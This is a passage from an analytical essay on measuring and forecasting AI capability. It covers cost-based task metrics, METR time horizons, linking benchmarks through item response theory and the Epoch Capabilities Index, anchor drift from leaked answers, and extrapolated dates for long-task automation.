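One likely reason is that a price depends on what the work is worth to the client as well as on what it takes to do. An online shop might pay $500 for a one-line correction to its checkout page because every hour of delay costs it sales, while another client might pay the same for ten hours of routine changes to a website. Prices also depend on urgency and the number of freelancers available, and none of these factors changes an AI system's chance of success.

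More broadly, the essay proposes recording several features of each task instead of looking for one that explains everything. Its starting list has eight: human time, the time a person takes when working with AI, the cost of a person's work, the combined cost of people and AI, the cost of doing the work in a real organisation, the calendar time it would take there, the price someone would pay for the result, and the bits of help a person gives an AI system. Researchers could then test which features predict success and decide what to record next by looking at the tasks where the predictions fail.

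A portfolio would also reveal gaps in a benchmark. If AI systems do worse on vague two-hour tasks than on precise ones, and a benchmark contains mostly precise ones because they are easier to mark, its time horizons will be longer than those the systems would achieve on real work. Recording how vague each task is would show the imbalance. But nobody has an intuition for a list of eight numbers, so judging whether a benchmark resembles real work becomes harder. According to the essay, forecasts fitted to so many features would probably also be less robust.

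### The combined cost of people and AI

If one number has to replace human time, the essay favours combined cost, which is

cost = hours of human work × hourly pay + spending on AI

Measuring combined cost lets baseliners use AI as they normally would, with the AI bill included in the total. That would help with benchmarks such as MirrorCode, a set of software tasks whose developers could not obtain human baselines. Long projects are also easier to measure this way, because the cost of several people's work, including handovers and reviews, can be added together. Combined cost also partly accounts for skill, through differences in pay. Three hours from an expert at $200 an hour cost the same as 12 hours from a beginner at $50, whereas human time would count the beginner's work as four times as long.

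Dollar cost is an unstable unit, however, because the price of AI changes quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose task A takes $300 of human work and $100 of AI, while task B takes $50 of human work and $400 of AI. Task B costs more, at $450 to A's $400. If the human work stays the same and the AI is 13 times cheaper a year later, A costs $308 and B costs $81, so A is now the more expensive task even though neither task has changed.

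Adjusting for the fall in AI prices would not fully correct this, because people would also work differently. Someone who now uses AI only to write tests might next year have it write the whole program. The essay's solution is to keep dated sets of tasks, one priced in the second quarter of 2026 and another in the first quarter of 2027, and to store their costs separately so that the unit stays fixed within each set. But combined cost still depends on the AI systems available on the date of pricing, so it is less independent of them than human time was meant to be.

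METR has also begun to measure work in money, with separate spending curves for people and AI agents. A note by METR (2026) gives each person and each agent a curve showing the score they reach for a given outlay. The outlay can be time or tokens, but comparing people with agents requires a common unit such as dollars. The note typically draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than people's. For example, an agent might make a program 2% faster for $1,000 but be unable to improve it further, while a person might need $2,500 for each 1%. The agent is cheaper for a 2% improvement, but only the person can deliver 3%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the resulting measure as a way to calculate when agents become more expensive than people.

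METR applied the idea to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. To find out how much human work this took, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls the figure very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, which a record of successful steps would leave out.

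Few other tasks have a human cost curve. METR (2026) observes that most good benchmarks for improving AI training algorithms report either no human baseline or only the score people reached after 8 or 40 hours. One or two points are too few to show where an agent's curve crosses a person's.

Evaluators increasingly need such curves. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. When that happens, the cost of having a person do the task sets only a lower limit on what the models can do. To find an upper limit, evaluators need costlier tasks, on which people can keep improving after the models have stopped. At $150 an hour, one person's 40-hour attempt costs $6,000, and a curve requires several attempts.

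## Putting different benchmarks and years on one scale

Harder and more expensive tasks can separate the strongest AI systems again, but scores on them can't be compared directly with scores on older benchmarks. A system that gets 30% on a new test may be much better than one that got 90% on an old test. Anyone tracking progress over several years therefore needs to put the tests on a common scale.

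Each benchmark covers only a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an example at each end of the range. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, though GPT-2 was much more capable. o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of working out which noun a pronoun refers to. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems all score near the top, so it no longer separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

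Linking tests from distant years requires tasks of intermediate difficulty or systems of intermediate ability. Without them, even running every system on every test would not be enough. A 2019 model would fail almost all of a 2026 test, and a 2026 model would pass almost all of a 2019 test. These results would show that the newer model is better but little about how much better.

### Linking through shared tasks

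Suppose testers include three tasks from an old test in a new one. Old systems' results give these tasks difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, while new systems' results give them difficulties of −2, −1 and 0. The numbers differ because the zero point of each scale is a convention. Each task is 2 units lower on the new scale, so adding 2 converts any number on the new scale to the old one. A system with an ability of 1 on the new scale has an ability of 3 on the old one.

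Suppose the answer to the third task has leaked into the new systems' training data. They solve it more often, so its difficulty on the new scale comes out at −3 instead of 0. The differences between the two scales are now 2, 2 and 5, with an average of 3. Testers who use the average will add 3 instead of 2 and overrate every new system by one unit, including any system that never saw the answer. One unit raises a 50% chance of success on a task to 73%, so the error could easily be mistaken for real progress.

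Testers call the shared tasks anchors and say an anchor drifts when its difficulty changes relative to the others. Leakage is one cause, but a task that uses a programming library may also become easier as people publish tutorials for it, or harder when the library changes.

In this example the leak is easy to spot because two anchors agree and the third does not. The median difference is still 2, the correct value. But if the answers to all three had leaked and each task had become 3 units easier, the differences would be 5, 5 and 5, and the anchors would all agree. To tell a uniform leak from a real improvement in the new systems, testers would need evidence beyond the anchors' results, such as results on newly written tasks of the same kind.

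The size of a unit is also arbitrary in models that let discrimination vary, so linking may require rescaling the numbers as well as shifting them. If the three difficulties were 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale and −2, 0 and 2 on the new, testers would halve each new number and then add 1. An error in the rescaling is especially harmful when measuring trends, because it makes all progress on the new test look faster or slower than it was.

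### Linking through shared systems

Most AI benchmarks have no tasks in common, so researchers usually link two benchmarks through systems that were tested on both. This works best when those systems' scores are far from 0% and 100%.

Suppose two tests have 200 questions each, and a system answers 198 correctly on the old test and two on the new one. Its log-odds are 4.6 and −4.6, so the new test appears to be 9.2 units harder. One more correct answer on the old test and one fewer on the new would increase the gap by 1.4 units, to 10.6. For a system that scores 50% on both tests, the same two changes would increase the gap by only 0.04 units.

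If no system has a middling score on both tests, researchers can link the two through a third test of intermediate difficulty, but each extra link adds error. If every link has a typical error of 0.3 units and the errors are independent, a chain of four links has a typical error of 0.6.

A system used to compare two tests also has to have the same setup in both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses many scores from outside sources, which often ran different models with different supporting software. Setup can greatly affect a score, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. If researchers used a model's better setup on only one test, they would misjudge the difference in difficulty between the two.

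### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale built from shared systems is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method. The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

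They then fitted the two-parameter model from item response theory, treating each benchmark as a single task and its average score as the chance of success. A benchmark's discrimination, which they call its slope, depends on how much its questions differ in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the slope is steep.

To fix the scale, the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capabilities of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. As with time horizons, the fit doesn't use release dates.

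Capability scores from the combined benchmarks also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons better than a typical individual benchmark did. Their R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare.

The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less reliable because nearly every model scores close to zero on them, where the curve is flat. The researchers think this makes the benchmarks look harder than they are. The method also gives a benchmark more influence if someone arbitrarily splits it in two, so reporting the two halves of a mathematics test separately would double the test's weight without adding any questions.

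The researchers also looked for a change in the speed of progress. In the best fit, capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. This was just below the ratio of 2 they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so the ratio of 1.95 is weak evidence of an acceleration by itself.

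The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and has a different scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also compares WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark, with ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ, so a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

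In November 2026 Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian version of the method, which gives each model a range of plausible scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Claude Fable 5.2 then led the index with 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 169. The Bayesian version also estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another, which is 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1.

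Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no margin of error because their scores are fixed. If new results showed that GPT-5 was weaker than it had seemed, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would change instead. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a model's score may change slightly even when its own results have not, because each update refits all the data.

Saturation can still affect the index. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, but Epoch AI then uses all of its scores, including those near 100%. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so Epoch AI treats anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identified this choice as a weakness. A cutoff of 99.9% gives a perfect score log-odds of 6.9, while a cutoff of 99% would give 4.6. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that difference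 amounts to 11 index points if we judge the model by that score alone, though its other scores would reduce the effect.

Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for particular domains. Its *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. It then rescales each domain so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet again scores 130 and GPT-5 again scores 150. Because each domain is scaled separately, a model that scores 160 in both mathematics and programming is not necessarily equally good at both.

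How well the scale will last is not yet known. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that the index left out models from before 2023. Extending it backwards with older, saturated benchmarks would test whether the method can link one generation of benchmarks to the next, as it will have to when today's benchmarks saturate.

### Holding the anchors fixed

Refitting everything together lets new benchmarks change the scores of old models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, prevents this by estimating the anchors first and then holding them fixed. Zhu needed a capability scale to measure how quickly the price of a given level of capability falls, because listed prices can miss the decline. If a company sells a better model at the same price as the old one, the listed price doesn't change, but a buyer now pays less for the old level of capability.

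Zhu's scale uses 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks, ten of which serve as anchors. Each anchor needed at least ten scores from models released before 1 July 2024 and ten from later models, so that it could connect the two periods. The later models' scores also had to have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points, which excluded saturated benchmarks. Zhu first fitted the anchors alone, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else.

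With this method, a new benchmark with only a few results cannot distort the connection between old and new models, but any fault in the anchors affects the entire scale. Developers' reports on their own models also supplied 40% of the anchors' scores, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks.

Zhu tested whether each anchor behaved the same way for models from different release periods. Six of the nine testable anchors behaved differently, in a pattern consistent with leakage into training data. A change in what developers train their models to do might produce a similar pattern. For seven of the ten anchors, a more direct test was impossible because nearly every model was newer than the benchmark and could have been trained on it.

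Removing the six suspect anchors hardly changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the distances between them. Under two of Zhu's three methods of handling measurement error, removing the anchors roughly halved the contribution of rising capability to the fall in prices. Across all three methods, with and without the suspect anchors, the estimated price of a given level of capability fell by between 29% and 59% a year.

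An almost perfect rank correlation is therefore only weak evidence that the estimated speed of progress is right. Likewise, in the example of the three shared tasks, the leaked answer doesn't change the order of the new systems, but it overrates all of them relative to the old ones.

### Getting more from a saturated test

Two systems that both answer every question correctly may still differ in how they reach the answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether these differences reveal which system is more capable. The paper groups past models by the half-year of their release and counts a question as saturated if the three best models from one half-year all answered it correctly. A language model then compares pairs of correct solutions to saturated questions, and the paper uses its judgments to estimate the capabilities of models from the next half-year.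 The paper checks these estimates against those models' results on the harder questions.

The comparisons worked well for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. The average squared error was 0.26, 5.3 times smaller than for a baseline using only the saturated scores. Simpler methods, such as measuring a solution's length and style or having the judge score one solution at a time, were not significantly better than the baseline.

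The factor of 5.3 is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline assumed no progress. It gave every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models, so a method could beat it partly by rating the new models higher as a group, without distinguishing between them.

When based on late-2024 models, the method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In four of the ten periods tested in science and mathematics, the comparisons did no better than the baseline. In programming, cybersecurity and science, errors were three to four times as large when the judge could not see the models' reasoning, which companies often do not release in full. Saturated tests can therefore supplement harder ones for a while, but they are least reliable when a new kind of system appears.

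### Human time as a link

Human time can put two benchmarks on one scale even if they share no tasks or systems. Suppose system A scores 35% on a set of two-hour tasks, and system B scores 65% on a set of 30-minute tasks. If each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, both systems have a time horizon of about one hour. METR used this approach for benchmarks that publish only an overall score. Where it had more detailed results, it excluded a benchmark if, for most models, the odds of failure rose by less than 28% with each doubling of human time, because a horizon would then mean very little.

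The comparison depends on the accuracy of both sets of human times. If the baseliners for only one benchmark were unusually slow or fast, its horizons could shift relative to the other's by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found, or about 1.2 doublings. This error cancels out between systems tested on the same tasks. Random errors in the times inflate leading systems' 50% horizons and lower the 80% horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might raise the 80% horizons by about 20%, with great uncertainty. Horizons can also exaggerate differences in ability because of the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes.

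The baseliners may also change over time. If better tools let them work twice as fast, a system's measured horizon would halve even though it could do the same work. Evaluators could detect this by having new baseliners repeat some of the old tasks as anchors. The repeats would add to the already high cost of timing people on long tasks.

METR no longer relies on human time alone. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 report includes a capability model called MCI alongside time horizons.

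### A straight line and an exponential curve

The capabilities of leading models rise in a roughly straight line on Epoch AI's index, while their time horizons grow exponentially on METR's chart. Lewis argued in August 2026 that the two charts show essentially the same trend with different vertical axes.

Suppose a company releases a new model every six months, and each one gains 5 points on the index. Epoch AI says that a gain of this size corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. If we also give each model the same set of four-hour tasks, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 per doubling of human time, the results are:

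| Model | Index | 50% time horizon | Success on four-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 150 | 1 hour | 23% |
| Second | 155 | 2 hours | 35% |
| Third | 160 | 4 hours | 50% |
| Fourth | 165 | 8 hours | 65% |
| Fifth | 170 | 16 hours | 77% |

Progress is steady when measured by the index and accelerates when measured by the horizon. On the four-hour tasks, it speeds up slightly and then slows down. All three columns describe the same five models, so we can't use them to determine which one shows how fast capability "really" grew.

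Lewis's explanation for the exponential curve is that the time a person needs for a task may multiply with each equal step in difficulty instead of rising by a fixed amount. A child who has not learned the times tables takes a little longer than an adult to multiply two small numbers, while someone with no advanced training might need weeks of study to answer an exam question that a mathematics PhD student can answer quickly. If so, steady gains in AI ability produce exponential growth in time horizons, and the curve partly reflects how the time people need grows with difficulty.

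Treating hours as units of capability also has strange consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. At the 80% success rate, the same step is only about 40% as large as all the progress before it, so its apparent size depends heavily on which horizon we use.

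The index avoids that result, but its units depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Without this assumption, we can rescale the capabilities in any way that preserves their order and still fit the data. Lewis notes that educational testers have the same trouble when they link school tests from different years. The gap between strong and weak pupils can appear to grow or shrink with age, depending on the method. Those testers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the index has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

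### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The choice of axis matters most for claims that progress has accelerated. Both the index and METR's time horizons show faster progress from 2024. Lewis suggests that the two measures may share a fault, so their agreement may not be independent evidence of acceleration.

Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and reasoning, just as developers released models trained to reason. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as the older ones. The index may therefore have shifted towards what the new models do best. METR's measurements went through a similar change at about the same time. The leading systems had mastered its very short tasks and were progressing through the longer software tasks of HCAST, which probably separate systems more sharply. If they do, a constant rate of improvement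 would look faster once systems reached the HCAST tasks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures but none on WeirdML. Lewis expects this pattern because WeirdML is a single benchmark, with no join between old and new tests. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers have not focused training on the kind of work WeirdML requires, which models must do without external tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Both explanations fit the evidence so far. Epoch AI adds that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so any real acceleration may not extend to AI capabilities in general.

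### Comparisons that survive

Epoch AI replies to part of this criticism by limiting what it claims for the index. It says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. Lewis would say that the steps are still equal only by the index's own definition. Defenders of time horizons have a stronger reply, because METR measures human time separately from AI results. The close fit between human time and AI results is therefore an empirical finding, as Lewis accepts, and an hour of human work means something even if it is not a unit of capability.

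The order of the models is the safest comparison because it is the same on all of these axes. It still depends on which benchmarks we include, so two models with similar scores may swap places when we add more programming tests. Predictions about particular tasks also don't depend on the choice of axis. The third model in the table has a 50% chance of completing a typical four-hour task, whether we express its ability as a score of 160 or as four hours.

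Comparisons in calendar time also hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. If a model released in November matches one released in March, its developer is eight months behind on all such scales. By contrast, "twice as capable" has no meaning on the index, because the index's zero point is arbitrary. On the time horizon, it means only that the model can complete tasks twice as long.

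Claims about acceleration need more support. They are more convincing if the same fixed set of tasks shows the change, those tasks cover the whole period with similar steepness, and the result holds on several reasonable scales. The 2024 speed-up has not clearly met these conditions.

Lewis compares the problem to one with early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so mercury and alcohol thermometers differed in the size of a degree, and physicists needed a theory of heat to settle the matter. Physicists also had fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, for checking any new instrument. AI researchers have very few equivalents, because an old benchmark is no longer a stable reference once models have learned its answers.

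## From a difficulty scale to a forecast date

A forecaster can turn a difficulty scale into a date in four steps: place a target task on the scale, measure the ability of AI systems released at different times, extend the trend, and find the date when the trend reaches the target. With time horizons, the last step is simple because the target and the systems' ability are both measured in hours, and most of the disagreement is about the first three steps.

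### Placing a target that nobody has attempted

Forecasters can place a target task on a scale of human completion time before any AI system attempts it. Even if nobody has timed the task, an experienced engineer can usually say whether it would take a person closer to a week or a year.

Item response theory alone can't forecast when AI will be able to do an unattempted task, because there are no successes or failures from which to estimate the task's difficulty. Suppose the best system has an ability of 3 and its successors gain one unit a year. They will reach a 50% chance of success in two years if the task's difficulty is 5, but in six years if it is 9. The existing results give no reason to choose 5 over 9. Epoch AI's index has the same limitation, since a model's score of 174 doesn't indicate which untested projects it could finish.

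To get from a difficulty scale to a date, a forecaster has to connect difficulty to something observable outside AI systems' results. *BRIDGE* connected it to the time humans need for a task, which multiplies by 2.26 with each unit of difficulty. A forecaster can also predict difficulty from a task's features, but these predictions are least accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks. If such a prediction is wrong by one unit and the *BRIDGE* relationship holds, the forecast's target is off by 1.2 doublings of human time.

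Of the other measures, Levin's Kt gives no usable number for an unsolved task. The number of bits of human help a failing system needs does measure how far it is from success, but these totals don't convert into success rates, so a falling total doesn't show when the system becomes likely to succeed without help.

Forecasts for work unlike METR's software tasks also need an adjustment. Naam calculated that extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research, a gap of about five doublings. If that ratio stayed constant and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, AI systems would reach a given length of real research task about 18 months later than the extrapolation suggests.

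### From 27 hours to a work month

With a constant doubling time, the formula is

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. A work month of about 167 hours is 6.2 times the longest of these, or 2.6 doublings. The table also includes a work year of 2,000 hours and a project of 125 work years, and compares METR's recent doubling time with its original one of about seven months.

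| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One work month | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One work year | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| 125 work years | 13.2 | 47 months (late 2030) | 92 months (mid-2034) |

An error in the starting horizon shifts the forecast date for every target by the same amount. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered is 1.2 doublings, or about four months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. An error in the doubling time shifts the dates for longer targets by more. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 delays the forecast date by nine months for a target of one work month, 21 months for one work year, and almost four years for 125 work years.

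The starting horizon and the doubling time should also come from the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's older set in February 2026, while the 27-hour horizon from November comes from new, harder tasks. Comparing the two gives a doubling about every eight months, less than half the pace that METR reported. METR's rough correction for errors in human times had already cut the 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and starting from that figure gives a doubling every five months. METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months avoids this problem to the extent that METR measured older and newer systems on the same tasks.

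None of these dates is based on tasks of the target length. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty was flat across tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, which shows that difficulty need not rise steadily with the time a task takes people.

Total hours may also overstate the difficulty of long projects. Cotra considers an extreme case in which every large software project divides cleanly into pieces of up to two weeks. Systems that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could then work on projects of any size, with some AI agents acting as managers and others doing the pieces. A 50% horizon of 80 hours is 1.6 doublings from 27 hours, so at the faster pace it would arrive in May 2027. Reliable success would come later. Cotra doubts that this approach would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

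### Curves that agree about the past

All the dates in the table assume that the doubling time stays constant. METR defends this assumption with its first six years of data, from 2019 to March 2025, which an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date). It also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

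More recent data leave more room for doubt. A reanalysis from early 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted an IRT model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in horizons. A quadratic and a power law both allowed faster growth, and the fourth shape levelled off. All four fitted METR's results about equally well, but they gave very different dates for a 50% chance of success:

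| Growth in ability | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
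| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The straight-line dates are later than the 3.6-month dates in the first table, partly because the reanalysis probably uses a calendar month of 730 hours rather than a month of 167 hours. The straight line doubles horizons every 4.3 months. Counting back at that rate from a one-month horizon in September 2028 gives a plausible horizon of 3.6 hours at the end of 2025 if a month is 730 hours. If a month is 167 hours, it gives under an hour, which is far too short. The longer month takes 2.1 more doublings to reach, which moves the forecast back nine months. The dates are also later because the reanalysis's data stop at GPT-5.2, well before the 27-hour result.

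A METR researcher objected that the reanalysis left out systems from before 2024, and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the full record back to GPT-2. The reanalysis's author added the older systems and found that the four curve shapes still fitted about equally well, though none followed the bend in the trend around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecast date ranges are also too narrow, because the model treats every human completion time as exact.

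The data don't settle the shape of the trend, so forecasters choose it mainly by argument. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used little of their computing power, but not once it used a large share. The main counterargument is that AI now speeds up AI research, which would shorten each doubling.

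### Does each doubling get easier?

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, represents this disagreement with a single number in its timelines model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". This factor sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. A factor of 1 gives exponential growth, and a factor below 1 gives faster than exponential growth.

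If general progress is steady, the factor r applies directly to waiting times, and n doublings take

first doubling time × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the second takes 3.2 months and the third 2.9. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029.

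If each doubling takes a fixed factor times as long as the one before, that factor makes little difference to the forecast for a nearby target but a large difference for a distant one. Going from 27 to 167 hours takes 8.7 months with a factor of 0.9, 9.5 months with 1 and 10.3 months with 1.1. Going from 27 hours to 125 work years takes 27, 47 and 90 months with the same three factors.

METR (2026), in its note on the limitations of time horizons, reports that changing this factor alone can move the model's date for an "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050. An Automated Coder is an AI that can take over all of an AI company's coding. One of the project's forecasters replied that the date could be even later, since the model allows factors above 1. With that forecaster's other settings at the time, a factor of 1 gave 2035.

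The note accepts one argument for a factor below 1. An AI that could do everything people can, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This gives little indication of when that would happen, and the data so far barely constrain the factor. The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, but METR's results barely moved the estimate of that date from the prior.

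### Typical tasks and random tasks

The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. "80% success on one-month tasks" could mean an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a one-month task picked at random.

Suppose a third of one-hour tasks are of average difficulty, a third are 3 units of log-odds easier and a third are 3 units harder. A system that succeeds on 80% of the average tasks succeeds on 99% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones. It succeeds on only 65% of random one-hour tasks, because the hard tasks lower its success rate more than the easy ones raise it. To reach 80% on random tasks, it needs tasks that are 1.4 units easier on average. If each doubling of length adds 0.6 units of difficulty, those tasks are about a fifth as long. At a 50% success rate, the gains and losses cancel, so the system does equally well on average-difficulty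 tasks and random tasks of the same length.

The reanalysis found an even bigger gap in METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones. The forecast date for one-month tasks at 80% success moved from February 2029 to October 2030 with the straight-line trend, and from February 2028 to January 2029 with the quadratic.

The reanalysis originally claimed that METR's published 80% horizons describe typical tasks and are therefore about ten times too long. METR staff replied that their curve is closer to the random-task version, because it uses the results of every task of a given length, easy or hard. For one recent system, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis estimated 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones. The author withdrew the claim about typical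 tasks but doubted that METR's curve matches either definition.

The true gap is probably smaller than tenfold. A statistician who works with METR also calculated horizons for random tasks and got results about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis counts errors in human times as real differences in difficulty. If METR's researchers estimate that a task takes one hour when it really takes eight, AI systems will fail it more often than expected for a one-hour task, and the model will overestimate how much one-hour tasks vary in difficulty. The statistician's own model avoided much of this problem by measuring horizons only on tasks that a person had completed.

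### Measuring against people instead of 50%

A fixed success rate may also be the wrong threshold for forecasting when AI will match people, because people fail more often on longer tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits METR's curve to the human baseliners and estimates that they succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks and about 3% of tasks that take a calendar month, or 7% of tasks that take a work month.

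The post therefore defines a system's human-relative horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If both trends continue exponentially, the human-relative horizon will reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon will reach it in November 2030.

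The human-relative horizon becomes extremely unstable as AI systems approach human reliability. Both success curves are straight lines in log-odds, and when they are nearly parallel, a tiny change in either moves their crossing point a long way. Each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.38 for people, 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. The resulting horizon was 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Opus 4.5. If better-paid baseliners could complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes.

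The forecast dates varied less than the horizons. The post used a hyperbola to project that AI would be more reliable than METR's baseliners at every task length by September 2026. If baseliners completed half of the 16-hour tasks, the date would move to December 2026, and if they completed 80%, to April 2027. METR's finding in November 2026 that public models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks fits the earlier dates reasonably well, but doesn't confirm them, because nobody has compared people and AI systems on tasks of every length.

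Which criterion to use depends on the purpose of the forecast. An employer choosing between staff and AI needs to know which is more reliable. Someone worried about a dangerous project needs to know the AI system's chance of completing it, even if most people would fail.

### Forecasting from training compute

Instead of extending ability over time, a forecaster can extend it over training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, found that ability rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute:

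ability = a × log(compute) + b

The predicted benchmark score is then the average chance of success over all the questions, given their difficulties and discriminations.

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of ability, and a question's difficulty is two units above the current model's ability. A model would need 100 times as much compute to have a 50% chance of answering it. If companies increase training compute fourfold a year, they would reach that amount in about 3.3 years. This calculation assumes that training methods stay the same. The relationship between compute and ability also varies with the kind of model.

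Truong and colleagues tested the approach on 6,612 snapshots of small models (4 million to 1 billion parameters), which had answered 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. They recorded the probability each model assigned to the right answer, which carries more information than whether it chose that answer. After calibrating the questions on some models, they needed only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate a new model's ability.

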